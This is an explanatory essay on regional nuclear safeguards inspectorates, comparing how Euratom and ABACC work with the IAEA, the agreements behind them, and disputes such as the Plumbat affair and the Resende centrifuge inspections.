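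Most of the other articles closely follow Euratom's Protocol, including its rules on observation and on agreed limits to the IAEA's inspection effort.

Euratom's members could answer the charge of privilege by pointing to their inspectorate, since the IAEA's rules required it to consider how independent that inspectorate was of plant operators. Japan accepted this argument and offered to meet the same standard. It won the lighter terms without regional partners, which suggests that they were not really a reward for being a region. However, the protocol does not explain how to measure equivalent independence, which is harder for a national ministry to prove than for a commission of several countries.

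### Observers and joint teams

According to Timerbaev, the IAEA began safeguards work in the Euratom countries in 1978. For more than a decade it relied on observers at some plants and joint teams at others.

Thorstensen and Chitumbo put fuel factories' share of the inspection effort under the 1973 agreement at 60%, although only seven of the roughly 130 facilities they list were fuel factories. At one factory that made ordinary uranium fuel, the IAEA was spending 450 inspector-days a year on observation, an average of more than one inspector on site every day. Joint teams at two factories making mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium, used 650 and about 400 IAEA inspector-days. These were extreme cases, but the IAEA managers considered the effort much higher than such plants required.

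The IAEA and Euratom also duplicated each other's laboratory work. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples in the Euratom countries, and Thorstensen and Chitumbo assume that Euratom took at least as many. About half of the combined total would have been enough. The two bodies were also developing separate video surveillance systems for the same job.

In 1991 the IAEA and Euratom jointly reviewed the arrangements. They found much duplication and far more inspection effort than the IAEA used elsewhere. Japan had worried that Euratom's members would be inspected too lightly, but by then they were receiving much more IAEA inspection than comparable countries without a regional inspectorate. A working group set up that September recommended in April 1992 that the two bodies drop both observation and joint teams.

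### One job, one person

On 28 April 1992 Blix and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed the New Partnership Approach in Brussels. Its main rule was "one job, one person". A single inspector would now do tasks that inspectors from both the IAEA and Euratom had attended, with quality control measures so that both bodies could rely on the result. They would also plan inspections together, use the same instruments and methods, share laboratory capacity so they needed fewer samples, and cooperate on research and training.

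The arrangement for power reactors without mixed-oxide fuel shows how this worked. Inspectors verify the whole inventory once a year and make three shorter visits at quarterly intervals. Shipments of spent fuel also have to be verified. One inspector from either organisation can carry out a quarterly visit, or the two bodies can share the visits equally. Euratom's inspectors can install and remove sealed camera units on these visits without an IAEA inspector present. A device on each unit records where it was installed and removed, and seals or similar protection should reveal any tampering. Staff from both bodies then review the recordings together in Luxembourg.

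Factories making low-enriched uranium fuel would have one full stocktaking a year and at most five routine interim inspections, provided these met the IAEA's requirements. At one mixed-oxide plant, the two bodies planned to replace continuous inspection with four or five days of inspection a month, using equipment to track the material in between. In 1967, West Germany's negotiators had similarly proposed fewer inspections and more automatic devices.

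A sceptic could call this delegation, because an IAEA conclusion might now rest on a camera that a Euratom inspector had installed. The IAEA answered that it still used its own criteria to determine which checks were necessary, made sure all of them took place, and drew its conclusions independently. I think this answer is sound where the IAEA can authenticate the equipment and the data. Its independence had come to depend less on having an IAEA inspector present and more on seals and location recorders. In 1995 engineers were still developing the tamper protection for one of the camera systems.

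### What the partnership saved

Thorstensen and Chitumbo give these figures for the IAEA's effort:

| Place | IAEA inspector-days a year before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched uranium fuel factory in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| Mixed-oxide fuel factory | about 650 | 330 |
| Another mixed-oxide fuel factory | about 410 | 290 in 1993, with 150 planned |
| All Euratom countries under the 1973 agreement | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

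The overall fall of 1,800 days equals six inspector-years, but the partnership does not account for all of it, because two large facilities had shut down in the meantime. The mixed-oxide factory that went from 650 days to 330 was also not fully operating, and the inspectors had dropped a very laborious method of tracking its material. The German uranium factory is better evidence of the partnership's effect. Inspectors there limited their visits mainly to those the IAEA's criteria required and sent one person to each interim inspection, and effort fell by 86%.

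The IAEA used some of the time it saved for safeguards in the newly independent states of the former Soviet Union, and it tested some of the methods for use in other countries. Thorstensen and Chitumbo thought parts of the approach could work elsewhere, as long as the IAEA's partner had the technical ability and the agency could still draw independent conclusions.

Piotr Szymanski, a former director of the Commission's nuclear safeguards, was equally satisfied. He judged that the partnership had greatly reduced inspections by both bodies while letting each reach its own conclusions, according to Sudakovova (2019), in *BREXATOM*. Both assessments come from officials of the organisations that made the deal. They support the savings with figures, but their evidence for effectiveness is that the inspections still met the IAEA's criteria, which is weaker than a test of whether the lighter regime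 would catch a diversion.

The Additional Protocol took effect in the EU in 2004 and gave the IAEA a different reason to reduce routine inspections. The integrated safeguards that followed relied on the agency's own conclusions about each country, as well as on the work Euratom's inspectors did for both bodies.

In a speech in October 2017, Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, said that the agency and Euratom had applied safeguards jointly for decades, "including through joint team inspections". *International Cooperation for Enhancing Nuclear Safety, Security, Safeguards and Non-proliferation* (Maiani, Abousahl and Plastino, 2018) reprints the speech.

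### Britain leaves Euratom

Britain's departure from Euratom shows what a country has to replace when it leaves a regional inspectorate. Euratom had inspected all of Britain's civilian nuclear facilities since 1973. As a nuclear-weapon state, Britain had no duty to accept IAEA safeguards, but it accepted them voluntarily under a three-party agreement with Euratom and the IAEA, signed in 1976. In March 2017 the government gave notice that it would leave Euratom along with the EU.

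Sudakovova, writing before the exit took effect, describes how much Britain had to do. It needed a new computer system for tracking nuclear material, which would run alongside Euratom's before replacing it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, the national regulator, had to recruit and train more safeguards inspectors. Parliament passed the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018 to give the new regime a legal basis. Under the draft withdrawal agreement, Britain would take ownership of Euratom's safeguards equipment on British territory and reimburse the EU. Britain also committed to matching the effectiveness and coverage of Euratom's system.

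The 1976 agreement with the IAEA and Britain's Additional Protocol could not continue unchanged, because Euratom was a party to both and handled Britain's reporting. Britain and the IAEA signed two-party replacements in June 2018, which took effect at the end of 2020. Britain's trade treaties also needed updating. Its nuclear cooperation treaty with Japan referred to the 1976 agreement, and the UK government's *UK Japan Protocol Amending Agreement Cooperation Peaceful Uses Nuclear Energy* (2023) replaced that reference.

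Britain therefore mainly had to rebuild the accounts, the inspectors and the law behind them. The IAEA had always drawn its own conclusions about the British material it inspected, so those did not need replacing. In one respect the new system is closer to self-inspection than anything the Soviet Union complained about, because British state officials now inspect British plants without Euratom.

The consequences would be more serious for a member without nuclear weapons. Britain could have let its IAEA agreement lapse without breaching Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but to comply, Germany would need a new agreement in force as soon as the 1973 one stopped covering it. Denmark and Ireland had their own agreements with the IAEA before they joined Euratom and might be able to revive them, but Germany and the other founders without nuclear weapons have met their Article III duty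 only through Euratom.

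## Neighbours inspecting each other: Brazil, Argentina and ABACC

Argentina and Brazil agreed in 1990 to inspect each other's nuclear plants. They created their inspectorate while both still refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. The IAEA's Board accepted their arrangements as meeting the treaty's requirements only years later. Euratom's members, by contrast, had an inspectorate before the treaty existed and fought to keep it.

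### From presidential visits to a treaty

In the 1980s the IAEA inspected only part of Brazil's and Argentina's nuclear programmes, because their agreements with it were of an older type that covered particular plants and materials. Both countries had also built uranium enrichment plants that no outside inspector saw. Such plants can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so each government had reason to wonder what the other was doing.

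Brazil and Argentina had competed for prestige and regional dominance for centuries, though as "rivals rather than mortal enemies", in the words of Physics Today's *ABACC to the future*. The armed forces intervened in both countries' governments in the 1960s and 1970s. Both returned to democracy in the mid-1980s, according to ABACC (1997), and their presidents began to make joint statements on nuclear policy in the same period. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) names seven of these statements between 1985 and 1990.

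The two presidents held some of their meetings at nuclear sites. José Sarney of Brazil saw Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina went to the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre at Iperó in 1988. Later that year Sarney visited Ezeiza, where Argentina was working on separating plutonium from spent fuel. A president touring a plant can't tell how much uranium it has processed, so these visits were not inspections. But each government had now shown the other its most sensitive sites, which it had to do before anyone could list the places to inspect.

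A joint group of scientists and officials regularly exchanged technical information and designed the mutual inspections that the presidents later adopted, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. A Brazilian participant recalls in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session* that the group met five or six times in 1990 to write common rules, which would give anyone who used nuclear material the same duties and rights in both countries. Until November, the plan was for each country's nuclear energy commission to inspect the other country, with no new organisation and no role for the IAEA.

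That plan would have given other countries little reason for confidence, though it might have satisfied the two governments. Presidents Fernando Collor and Carlos Menem went further when they met at Foz do Iguaçu, on the border, on 28 November 1990. They approved the common accounting system and agreed to negotiate a joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA based on it. Marzo and colleagues, who work for ABACC, explain that the two governments wanted to show the world that their programmes were peaceful.

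They put the bilateral part into a treaty signed in Guadalajara, Mexico, on 18 July 1991. The treaty allows both countries to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. It also set up the Common System of Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials and created ABACC to run it. Both Congresses approved the treaty, and it took effect on 12 December that year.

An annex to the treaty sets out the system's basic rules, such as the points at which safeguards on material begin and end, and the two countries can change them only by amending the treaty. ABACC's governing Commission approves the detailed procedures, which are easier to update, and each plant has its own manual. The first version of the system matched the older IAEA agreements. After the two governments decided to accept comprehensive safeguards, the system was rewritten to fit INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement.

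### A small staff and borrowed inspectors

ABACC's Commission has four members, two from each country. A Secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians does the daily work, with the help of 11 administrative and auxiliary staff, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). An Argentine and a Brazilian hold the two top posts, Secretary and Deputy Secretary, and swap them every year.

ABACC's inspectors work in their own countries' nuclear industry, and the Secretariat calls them in for particular missions. Each country nominates its own people, and the Commission appoints them. In 2024 the Secretariat could choose from 53 Brazilians and 47 Argentines. It used 55 of them for a total of 543 inspector-days of inspections, or about ten days each. ABACC considers this arrangement an advantage because it thinks people from the industry make more effective inspectors.

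ABACC sends only Brazilians to inspect plants in Argentina and only Argentines to inspect plants in Brazil, because having inspectors check their own colleagues would be an obvious weakness. ABACC says this arrangement keeps the results impartial.

ABACC left the two national safeguards authorities in place, and they still supervise the operators. Marzo and colleagues caution against mistaking ABACC for a binational authority, because it verifies what the two countries declare. In Europe, by contrast, companies report directly to the Commission.

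### One inspection from notice to report

At the annual stocktaking of an Argentine factory that makes fuel from natural uranium, ABACC's inspectors are Brazilian, and the IAEA normally sends its own inspectors too. The IAEA must give ABACC and Argentina at least a week's notice of a routine visit to this factory, or at least 24 hours' notice for a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%. How often inspectors come depends on factors including the type and amount of material, how long it would take to convert it for a weapon, and the quality of the plant's measurements, according to a conference abstract for ABACC (Dias, 2024).

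The Brazilians start at ABACC's headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. The operations staff brief them on the state of the factory and any unresolved discrepancies from earlier visits, and together they discuss what to measure and how many items to sample. The accounting staff give them working papers that show the stock at the last inspection and every change since. The inspectors also pick up seals, sample flasks and measuring equipment.

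At the factory, the operator's staff accompany the inspectors throughout. The inspectors check the factory's records against the reports it sent. They count and identify items, weigh some, and measure others with instruments that don't damage the material. They also test the operator's measuring system, take samples, replace seals and review camera footage. ABACC's inspectors are responsible for coordinating the work with the IAEA's, and both bodies audit the books with the same software, which ABACC developed.

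The inspectors write the report themselves. Besides giving their measurements, they must comment on whether the checks were appropriate, record which discrepancies they resolved and which they did not, and recommend further action if necessary. Marzo and colleagues explain that the report has to be detailed and conclusive because the inspectors are not permanent staff. They may be back at their usual jobs by the time someone at headquarters has a question.

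Headquarters then evaluates the report and notifies Argentina's national authority of the conclusions. A discrepancy that nobody can explain may become an "anomaly", which the Secretariat must report to the Commission. The Commission informs the country concerned. If it finds that the country has broken its commitments, it informs both governments, and the country must correct the problem. ABACC's procedure ends there, whereas Euratom's can end with the European Commission taking away a company's nuclear material.

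### A year's work

ABACC carried out 119 inspections in 2025, seven more than the year before. It had 98 inspectors, 75 facilities under safeguards and 45 surveillance cameras, and the two countries held 4,780 significant quantities of nuclear material. Euratom's inspectorate did roughly ten times as many inspections in 2016. The annual report for 2024 contains no budget figure, but it has a more detailed breakdown of the work:

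| 2024 | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities at the end of the year | 50 | 25 |
| Inspections of a physical stocktaking | 30 | 18 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to verify design information | 39 | 22 |
| Inspector-days | 156 | 387 |

Brazil had half as many facilities as Argentina but took two and a half times as many inspector-days. Much of the difference probably came from the Angra 2 power station, which moved spent fuel into dry storage between April and September and needed ABACC inspectors there almost continuously. The number of unannounced inspections in Brazil is probably related to its enrichment plants. Brazil has three of the two countries' five, and ABACC and the IAEA have special arrangements for unannounced visits to such plants.

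ABACC's inspectors also took 56 environmental samples that year, whereas Euratom does not routinely use them to look for undeclared activity.

ABACC's workload has grown much faster than its staff. In its first 30 years, the two countries' uranium inventory tripled and their plutonium inventory grew fivefold, while the number of permanent officers stayed the same. ABACC has managed partly by sharing equipment with the IAEA. It owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries in 2024. The two agencies also share training. In December 2025, ABACC taught six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA how to inspect Brazil's enrichment plants, with help from the Brazilian navy and the state company that operates one of them (ABACC, 2025).

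### The Quadripartite Agreement

Brazil, Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement in Vienna on 13 December 1991, the day after the Guadalajara treaty took effect and before ABACC had carried out any inspections. The agreement came into force on 4 March 1994, after both countries' Congresses had ratified it.

Argentina and Brazil accept safeguards on all nuclear material in "all nuclear activities" under Article 1 of the *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (Centre for International Law, 1991). Euratom's members accepted them on material in "all peaceful nuclear activities", as Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, in the *1973 Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands* (Centre for International Law, 1973). Argentina and Brazil had not joined that treaty and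 could not base their agreement on it, so they "voluntarily requested" the safeguards, according to their agreement's preamble.

The missing word "peaceful" affects material that a country moves to a military use other than weapons, such as submarine fuel. The 1973 agreement provides for safeguards to stop applying to this material, while the Quadripartite Agreement requires the country to arrange special procedures for it with the IAEA.

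Article 2 divides the work much as Articles 2 and 3 of the Euratom text do, with ABACC in the Community's place. The IAEA must be able to verify the common system's findings for itself and must take due account of the system's "technical effectiveness". The model agreement uses the same phrase, but the Euratom text has only "effectiveness", which arguably leaves more room to give credit for who the inspectors are as well as how well they measure.

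### Two conclusions from one set of samples

Article 1 of the Quadripartite Agreement's Protocol sets out as its first principle that ABACC and the IAEA must each reach their "own independent conclusions". The two bodies must also coordinate to avoid unnecessary duplication, work jointly wherever feasible using compatible criteria, and protect technological secrets. The opening article of Euratom's Protocol mentions only the aim of avoiding duplication.

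The Quadripartite Agreement doesn't require the IAEA to work through observation whenever it can. IAEA inspectors work alongside ABACC's, and then the two bodies draw their conclusions separately. This difference from the Euratom arrangement probably reflects the IAEA's experience of observing Euratom's inspectors, which it was reviewing in 1991.

However, the evidence that ABACC and the IAEA use overlaps a great deal. Under Article 16 of the Protocol, ABACC sends the IAEA reports on all the inspections it performs under the agreement, whereas Euratom reports only on those that IAEA staff did not attend. Under Article 17, ABACC and the IAEA take samples together from the same randomly selected items, unless ABACC doesn't need any.

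Shared sampling has a cost. Suppose a factory has 200 drums of uranium powder and has falsified the contents of ten. If ABACC and the IAEA both sample the same 20 drums, the chance that they miss all ten is:

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191) ≈ 0.34

So they have about a 66% chance of finding a false drum. If each picked its own 20 drums at random, the chance that both missed would be 0.34 × 0.34, or about 12%, and the chance of finding one would rise to 88%. Each laboratory would do the same amount of work, but the factory would have to open more drums.

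In return, the IAEA gets a direct check on ABACC. When two laboratories measure the same drum and disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake or falsified its result, and the IAEA can find out which. With separate samples, it would have nothing to compare. Article 2 requires the IAEA to verify ABACC's findings, so it has good reason to accept somewhat less coverage of the factory. The agreement also allows it to request extra samples to make up the loss.

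### A promise of equal treatment

Article 2 of the Protocol requires the IAEA to treat Argentina, Brazil and ABACC no less favourably than it treats states and regional systems with "comparable" functional independence and technical effectiveness. Euratom's agreement didn't need such a clause because Euratom was the standard that others, such as Japan, had to match. The Quadripartite Agreement uses ABACC's own level of independence and effectiveness as the standard, although ABACC had no record of inspections when the parties signed.

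The clause gives Brazil and Argentina a claim to whatever terms Euratom negotiates, as long as the IAEA agrees that the two regional systems are comparable, but the Protocol contains no test of comparability.

The two agreements differ in several other ways:

| Matter | 1973 Euratom agreement | Quadripartite Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the regional inspectorate | Operators send them | The two states send them, using operators' records |
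| Design information | The Community and the IAEA examine it jointly | ABACC and the IAEA each examine it |
| Agreed estimate of inspection effort at a plant | Counts as the actual maximum in normal operation | Counts as the actual effort in normal operation |
| Material moving between members | Exempt from the IAEA's checks on transfers | The IAEA may check it before it moves |
| The IAEA's conclusions | Go to the Community, for the use of the interested parties | Go to ABACC, and concern a particular state |
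| Duration | As long as the states belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty | As long as the two states belong to the Guadalajara treaty |

The Euratom text treats its members as a single territory for several purposes, while the Quadripartite Agreement treats Argentina and Brazil separately. The IAEA keeps a separate inventory for each country and can check uranium before it leaves a Brazilian plant for an Argentine one. This makes it easier for the agency to reach a conclusion about one country without relying on the other.

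### How two treaties came to accept the agreement

The last row of the table became a problem when Argentina and Brazil began to join wider treaties. The Quadripartite Agreement would have ended if the Guadalajara treaty had ended, even if the two countries had made other promises in the meantime.

The first of those promises came under the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the 1967 agreement creating a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America. Argentina and Brazil had worried that special inspections requested by other members could cause conflict. Amendments left such inspections to the IAEA alone, and the treaty was in force in both countries by May 1994. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in February 1995, and Brazil followed in 1998.

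Both treaties require a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. On 15 June 1995 the IAEA's Board authorised the agency's secretariat to exchange letters with the governments concerned, confirming that the Quadripartite Agreement satisfied this requirement, so the two countries did not have to negotiate new agreements. The IAEA's *Agreement of 13 December 1991 Between the Republic of Argentina* (2000) describes this decision and reproduces Brazil's final exchange.

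The agency published the results as three modifications to INFCIRC/435, the document that contains the Quadripartite Agreement. The first, which the IAEA dates to 1997, covers Argentina under both the Treaty of Tlatelolco and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil needed two modifications because it had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it first exchanged letters. The Centre for International Law's *1997 Agreement by Exchange of Letters with the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1997) deals only with Tlatelolco, and the Board approved it on 10 June 1997. The Board approved Brazil's second exchange, which covers both treaties, on 20 September 1999.

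The 1999 letters also keep the agreement's provisions in force for Brazil for as long as it belongs to any one of the three treaties, so Brazil can't end its IAEA safeguards simply by leaving the arrangement with Argentina.

The letters did not change how inspections are done. No change was needed, because the agreement already covered all nuclear material in both countries, its rules followed INFCIRC/153, and the IAEA was a party to it, as Article III requires. The Board accepted the IAEA's own agreement with the two countries and ABACC. It did not find that the Guadalajara treaty or ABACC's inspections were equivalent to IAEA safeguards.

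ABACC's role in bringing the two countries into the Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to judge. A paper from DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, credits ABACC with laying the foundation. Brazil's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) attributes the country's decision to join to the easing of tensions after the Cold War and to the treaty's stronger position after 1995, when its members improved their review process. Both explanations can be true. When Brazil joined in 1998, it had been under comprehensive safeguards for four years, so membership required little new inspection.

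### The neighbour's motive

Argentina and Brazil think ABACC contributes more than reporting and joint inspections. The research project VeSPoTec, in *New Perspectives on Nuclear Verification*, calls ABACC's founding principle "neighbour-watching neighbour". Each country would be among the first threatened if the other built a bomb, so each has a stronger reason to look for signs of one than an IAEA official in Vienna who is responsible for more than 180 countries.

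A neighbour may also know better where to look. ABACC's inspectors work with similar equipment at home and return to the same few dozen sites year after year. ABACC can also adapt its methods to those sites, while the IAEA needs procedures it can defend as fair to all its members. The IAEA inspects as well, so Brazil (2015) describes all its nuclear material as "doubly verified".

ABACC's Secretary in 2024, Marco Marzo, thinks the IAEA should make more use of regional systems. In *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, Marzo (2025) calculates that about 37% of the IAEA's 2023 safeguards spending went on countries that Euratom or ABACC inspectors already covered. In 1999, experts advising the agency's director general proposed ways to take regional systems into account when planning and evaluating inspections. Marzo says the secretariat has ignored these proposals.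 He also complains that the agency considers a regional system's effectiveness but has never published the standard it uses.

The second complaint is stronger. The 37% doesn't show that the IAEA is wasting money, because many of these countries have large nuclear industries and would be expensive to inspect anyway. But a regional inspectorate can hardly persuade the IAEA to rely on it more if nobody will tell it what it has to achieve. Publishing a standard would also help the IAEA justify refusing to do so.

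The argument that rivals have a motive to inspect each other closely has two weak points. First, a government that finds something suspicious may prefer to settle it privately with its neighbour, although the Quadripartite Agreement makes this harder because the IAEA receives ABACC's reports and usually has inspectors at the plant. Second, the motive comes from a rivalry that the two governments created ABACC partly to end. Marzo now describes their relationship as a strategic partnership. As Argentina trusts Brazil more, it has less reason to look hard, and after more than 30 years its inspectors are probably watchful more out of routine and training than fear.

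ABACC's officials have nevertheless recommended the model to countries with much more to fear from each other. Antonio Oliveira, then its Argentine secretary, told the news agency IPS that it could be very helpful in the Middle East, in Korea, or between India and Pakistan. Governments there would have a strong motive to inspect each other thoroughly, but they would also find it much harder to let each other's inspectors in. Even Argentina and Brazil, which had never been mortal enemies, needed several years of presidential meetings and plant visits before they sent their first inspectors across the border.

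## Is a regional inspector independent of the states it inspects?

As the rivalry between Argentina and Brazil fades, other countries have to ask whether ABACC's inspectors could report something that both governments wanted to keep secret. Euratom's critics have asked a similar question about the European Commission since the 1960s.

### The test in the agreements

Article 79(b) of the Quadripartite Agreement, in the Centre for International Law's text, requires the IAEA to consider several factors when deciding how often to inspect a plant. These include how far the plant's operators are "functionally independent" of ABACC's safeguards and how fully ABACC has set up the required accounting system. The IAEA also considers how promptly ABACC reports, how well those reports match its own checks, and how much material is unaccounted for.

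Functional independence means that the people who check the accounts don't work for the people who keep them. If the manager of a fuel factory also kept the inspectorate's books, a shortage could disappear from both sets of books. The other criteria mostly measure competence, and applying them takes the IAEA little extra work because it already has ABACC's reports and its own measurements.

None of the criteria covers independence from governments. Article 79(b) does not address who appoints the inspectorate's leaders, who pays for it, or who could order it to drop an inquiry. This gap matters most when the state is the operator. The state-owned company INB runs Brazil's commercial enrichment plant at Resende with centrifuges that the navy designed. ABACC could be entirely independent of INB's managers and still answer to the government that owns INB.

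ABACC's governing Commission consists of government officials. ABACC's *Annual Report 2004* (2004) lists the members as the heads of the two countries' nuclear authorities and a senior official from each foreign ministry. Euratom's inspectors are employed by the European Commission, so they are more independent of national governments.

The comparison with the IAEA's own checks also works only where the IAEA has measured something. If an inspectorate reported honestly for 20 years and then suppressed one finding at a site the IAEA had not visited, its record would still look almost perfect.

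Article 74(d) lets ABACC conclude that unusual circumstances require further limits on the IAEA's access, a power that the IAEA's model agreement gives to the state. ABACC and the IAEA must then work out how the IAEA can still do its job. If governments put pressure on ABACC, it could use this power to shield a plant, but not secretly, because the IAEA's director general must report every such arrangement to the Board.

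### Two hundred tons of uranium

In 1968 a shipload of uranium vanished from Euratom's control in the Plumbat affair. Time's *Uranium* traces it to a contract of 29 March 1968, in which Asmara Chemie, a West German petrochemical firm, agreed to buy 200 tons of uranium oxide for $3.7 million. Asmara had never bought uranium before. In August, Asmara and the Belgian seller told the European authorities that the cargo would go to SAICA, a Milan paint company that had never used uranium. SAICA was supposed to mix it with another substance and return it in the same 560 drums, according to Time.

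The drums left Antwerp on the *Scheersberg A*. They were labelled "plumbat", which suggests a lead compound. The ship later turned up empty at Iskenderun in Turkey. According to most accounts, the uranium went to Israel.

Euratom discovered the loss through its own routine inquiry two months after the ship sailed, when it asked SAICA whether the uranium had arrived and SAICA said no. According to Time, Euratom opened an investigation but had no police powers, and after a few months it asked security services for help. The public did not hear about the affair until 1977. Euratom had no international inspectorate to report to in 1968 because it did not yet have an agreement with the IAEA.

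Euratom's accounting system worked, but too late to stop the ship. Euratom had been told before the cargo left that a petrochemical firm was sending uranium to a paint company. Not stopping the shipment was a failure of judgement, and nothing suggests that either company had any influence over Euratom's officials. The doubt about independence concerns the investigation that followed. When Time asked in 1977 whether an earlier West German government had been involved, officials in Bonn would neither confirm nor deny it. If it had been, Euratom would have needed help from a state with a strong interest in the investigation failing.

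A duty to report to the IAEA might not have helped much. Under the IAEA's standard rules, which Articles 9 and 12 of the Quadripartite Agreement follow, full accounting starts only once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. Before that stage, a country has to report only the quantity, composition and destination of its exports. At best, the IAEA would have received the same false destination as Euratom.

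### Mislabelled drums

Transnuklear, a subsidiary of the nuclear fuel firm Nukem, transported nuclear fuel and waste in West Germany. The Transnuklear scandal began in March 1987, when one of the company's new managing directors discovered that employees had paid about 6 million marks in bribes to staff at German power plants over five years. The company complained to the public prosecutor in Hanau at the beginning of April, according to Pont's *La màfia nuclear* (1988).

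The nuclear part of the affair came out that December. Transnuklear had sent some 2,400 drums of low-level waste to a nuclear centre at Mol in Belgium for treatment. The new head of Transnuklear's waste division, working with the centre, found that 321 of the returned drums were mislabelled and contained waste from a Belgian reactor. This account comes from a speech by a Nukem spokesman, who had an obvious interest in playing the affair down. However, according to *Transnuklear/NUKEM Affair* (Denton, 1988), a memorandum for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the IAEA official responsible for the case considered the speech accurate.

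In 1985 Nukem sampled 50 drums of ash from waste burned at Mol and found that some samples exceeded the enrichment limit in Transnuklear's storage licence. In January 1988 the West German authorities suspended Nukem's operating licence and accused the company of not informing them promptly and fully.

By then the companies faced allegations that they had supplied weapons material to Libya and Pakistan. Euratom and the IAEA jointly inspected both companies that January. They took a complete inventory of the nuclear material, made extra checks on waste stores and containers, and found no significant irregularities in the handling of safeguarded material. Denton visited officials in Europe the following month, and all of them had concluded that the irregularities involved only low-level waste.

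Critics saw a much larger failure. Science for Peace's *A Nuclear Watergate* describes several thousand drums containing high-level waste, including plutonium, and questions whether the nuclear industry was willing or able to run a safeguards programme. The IAEA publicly rejected an accusation that it had neglected its duty, as reported in JPRS's *Nuclear Developments* (1988), an American collection of translated press reports.

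In April 1988 Euratom's safeguards director, Wilhelm Gmelin, told a committee of the West German parliament about three violations. A British minister assured Parliament that none of them concerned material in Britain, and reported in June that the European Commission's investigation had found no breach of safeguards but some management failures at Mol in accounting for waste (Hansard, 1988).

Neither Euratom nor the IAEA discovered the mislabelling, and there is no sign that either knew about it and kept quiet. Safeguards cover low-level waste only lightly, so even a fully independent inspectorate could have missed the drums. The IAEA's presence was more useful afterwards, because the joint inventory meant that outsiders did not have to take the Commission's word that nothing was missing. Without the IAEA, a European institution alone would have been clearing European companies of arming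 other countries.

### The screens at Resende

ABACC accepted a safeguards plan for Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende before the IAEA did. The dispute was about how much inspectors could see of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Brazil wanted to keep them behind panels because, it said, their magnetic-bearing design was a commercial secret. The IAEA wanted a better view to be sure nobody was diverting uranium, since inspectors who can see how the machines are connected are more likely to spot an unauthorised arrangement.

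ABACC's secretariat agreed with Brazil on an approach in September 2003. ABACC's Commission then asked a group of specialists to review it. The group met in February 2004 and recommended additional measures, which the Commission approved in April and Brazil's national authority accepted.

That same month, IAEA inspectors visited Resende, and Brazil stopped them from viewing many of the centrifuge components (Arms Control Association, *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*). Brazil's foreign ministry defended the country's record in a note published by Agência Brasil (2004), pointing out that Brazil had complied with both ABACC's and the IAEA's safeguards since 1994.

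Outside experts suspected that Brazil was hiding where its technology came from. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* suggests that a look at the machines might have shown that Brazil had obtained design data from Urenco, a European enrichment company. Squassoni and Fite, in *Brazil as Litmus Test*, also mention rumours of a Pakistani design. Neither account proves that Brazil acquired its technology improperly.

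Talks with the IAEA restarted in Vienna in September. On 19 October, Brazil let the agency's inspectors see pipes and valves but kept other components covered. Inspectors returned in November, and ABACC and the IAEA tested a way to use photographs to check the layout of the first cascade, or group of linked centrifuges. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, announced an agreement in principle on 25 November. He was confident that it would allow "credible inspections" while protecting Brazil's commercial secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

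Under the apparent compromise that Squassoni and Fite describe, Brazil could cover the bearings in the plant's first module, which was to have four cascades, but had to redesign the casings for later modules. The plan also added cameras, seals and similar measures where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades, on the reasoning that inspectors who monitor what goes in and out need to see less of what happens in between. Critics replied that the IAEA did not measure the capacity of individual centrifuges, so an operator could understate it and use the surplus to enrich undeclared uranium.

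ABACC's part in this can be read in two ways. ABACC stresses that its own approach was the basis of the talks with the IAEA from the beginning, and the final settlement did leave the most sensitive parts covered from view, so ABACC had not accepted something that the IAEA considered absurd. But ABACC's own experts had asked for more than its secretariat first agreed with Brazil.

A sceptic could question ABACC's independence because Brazil was represented on both sides of the negotiation. Odair Dias Gonçalves headed Brazil's nuclear energy commission, the national authority that accepted ABACC's extra measures, and also sat on the ABACC Commission that approved them. He defended the panels to TerraDaily, saying that Brazil had never denied access and that inspectors had accepted similar panels at its pilot plant. His two positions don't show that ABACC's technical judgement was wrong, but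 the IAEA was the only inspectorate in the dispute whose decisions did not need a Brazilian official's approval.

### Fuel for a submarine

Brazil's plan for a nuclear-powered submarine raises a harder problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid such submarines, but inspectors can't follow the fuel on patrol, so the uranium could be out of their sight for years. A government that wanted a bomb could use the submarine as cover for removing the uranium. Squassoni and Fite expected that fuel enriched to even 20% would require significantly more intrusive inspections at the plant that made it.

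Under Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement, Brazil must inform the IAEA through ABACC and declare that the fuel will not go into nuclear explosives while the special procedures apply. Brazil and the IAEA then make an arrangement, which should specify as far as possible when the procedures apply. Brazil must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the fuel. Ordinary safeguards resume once the fuel returns to other nuclear work.

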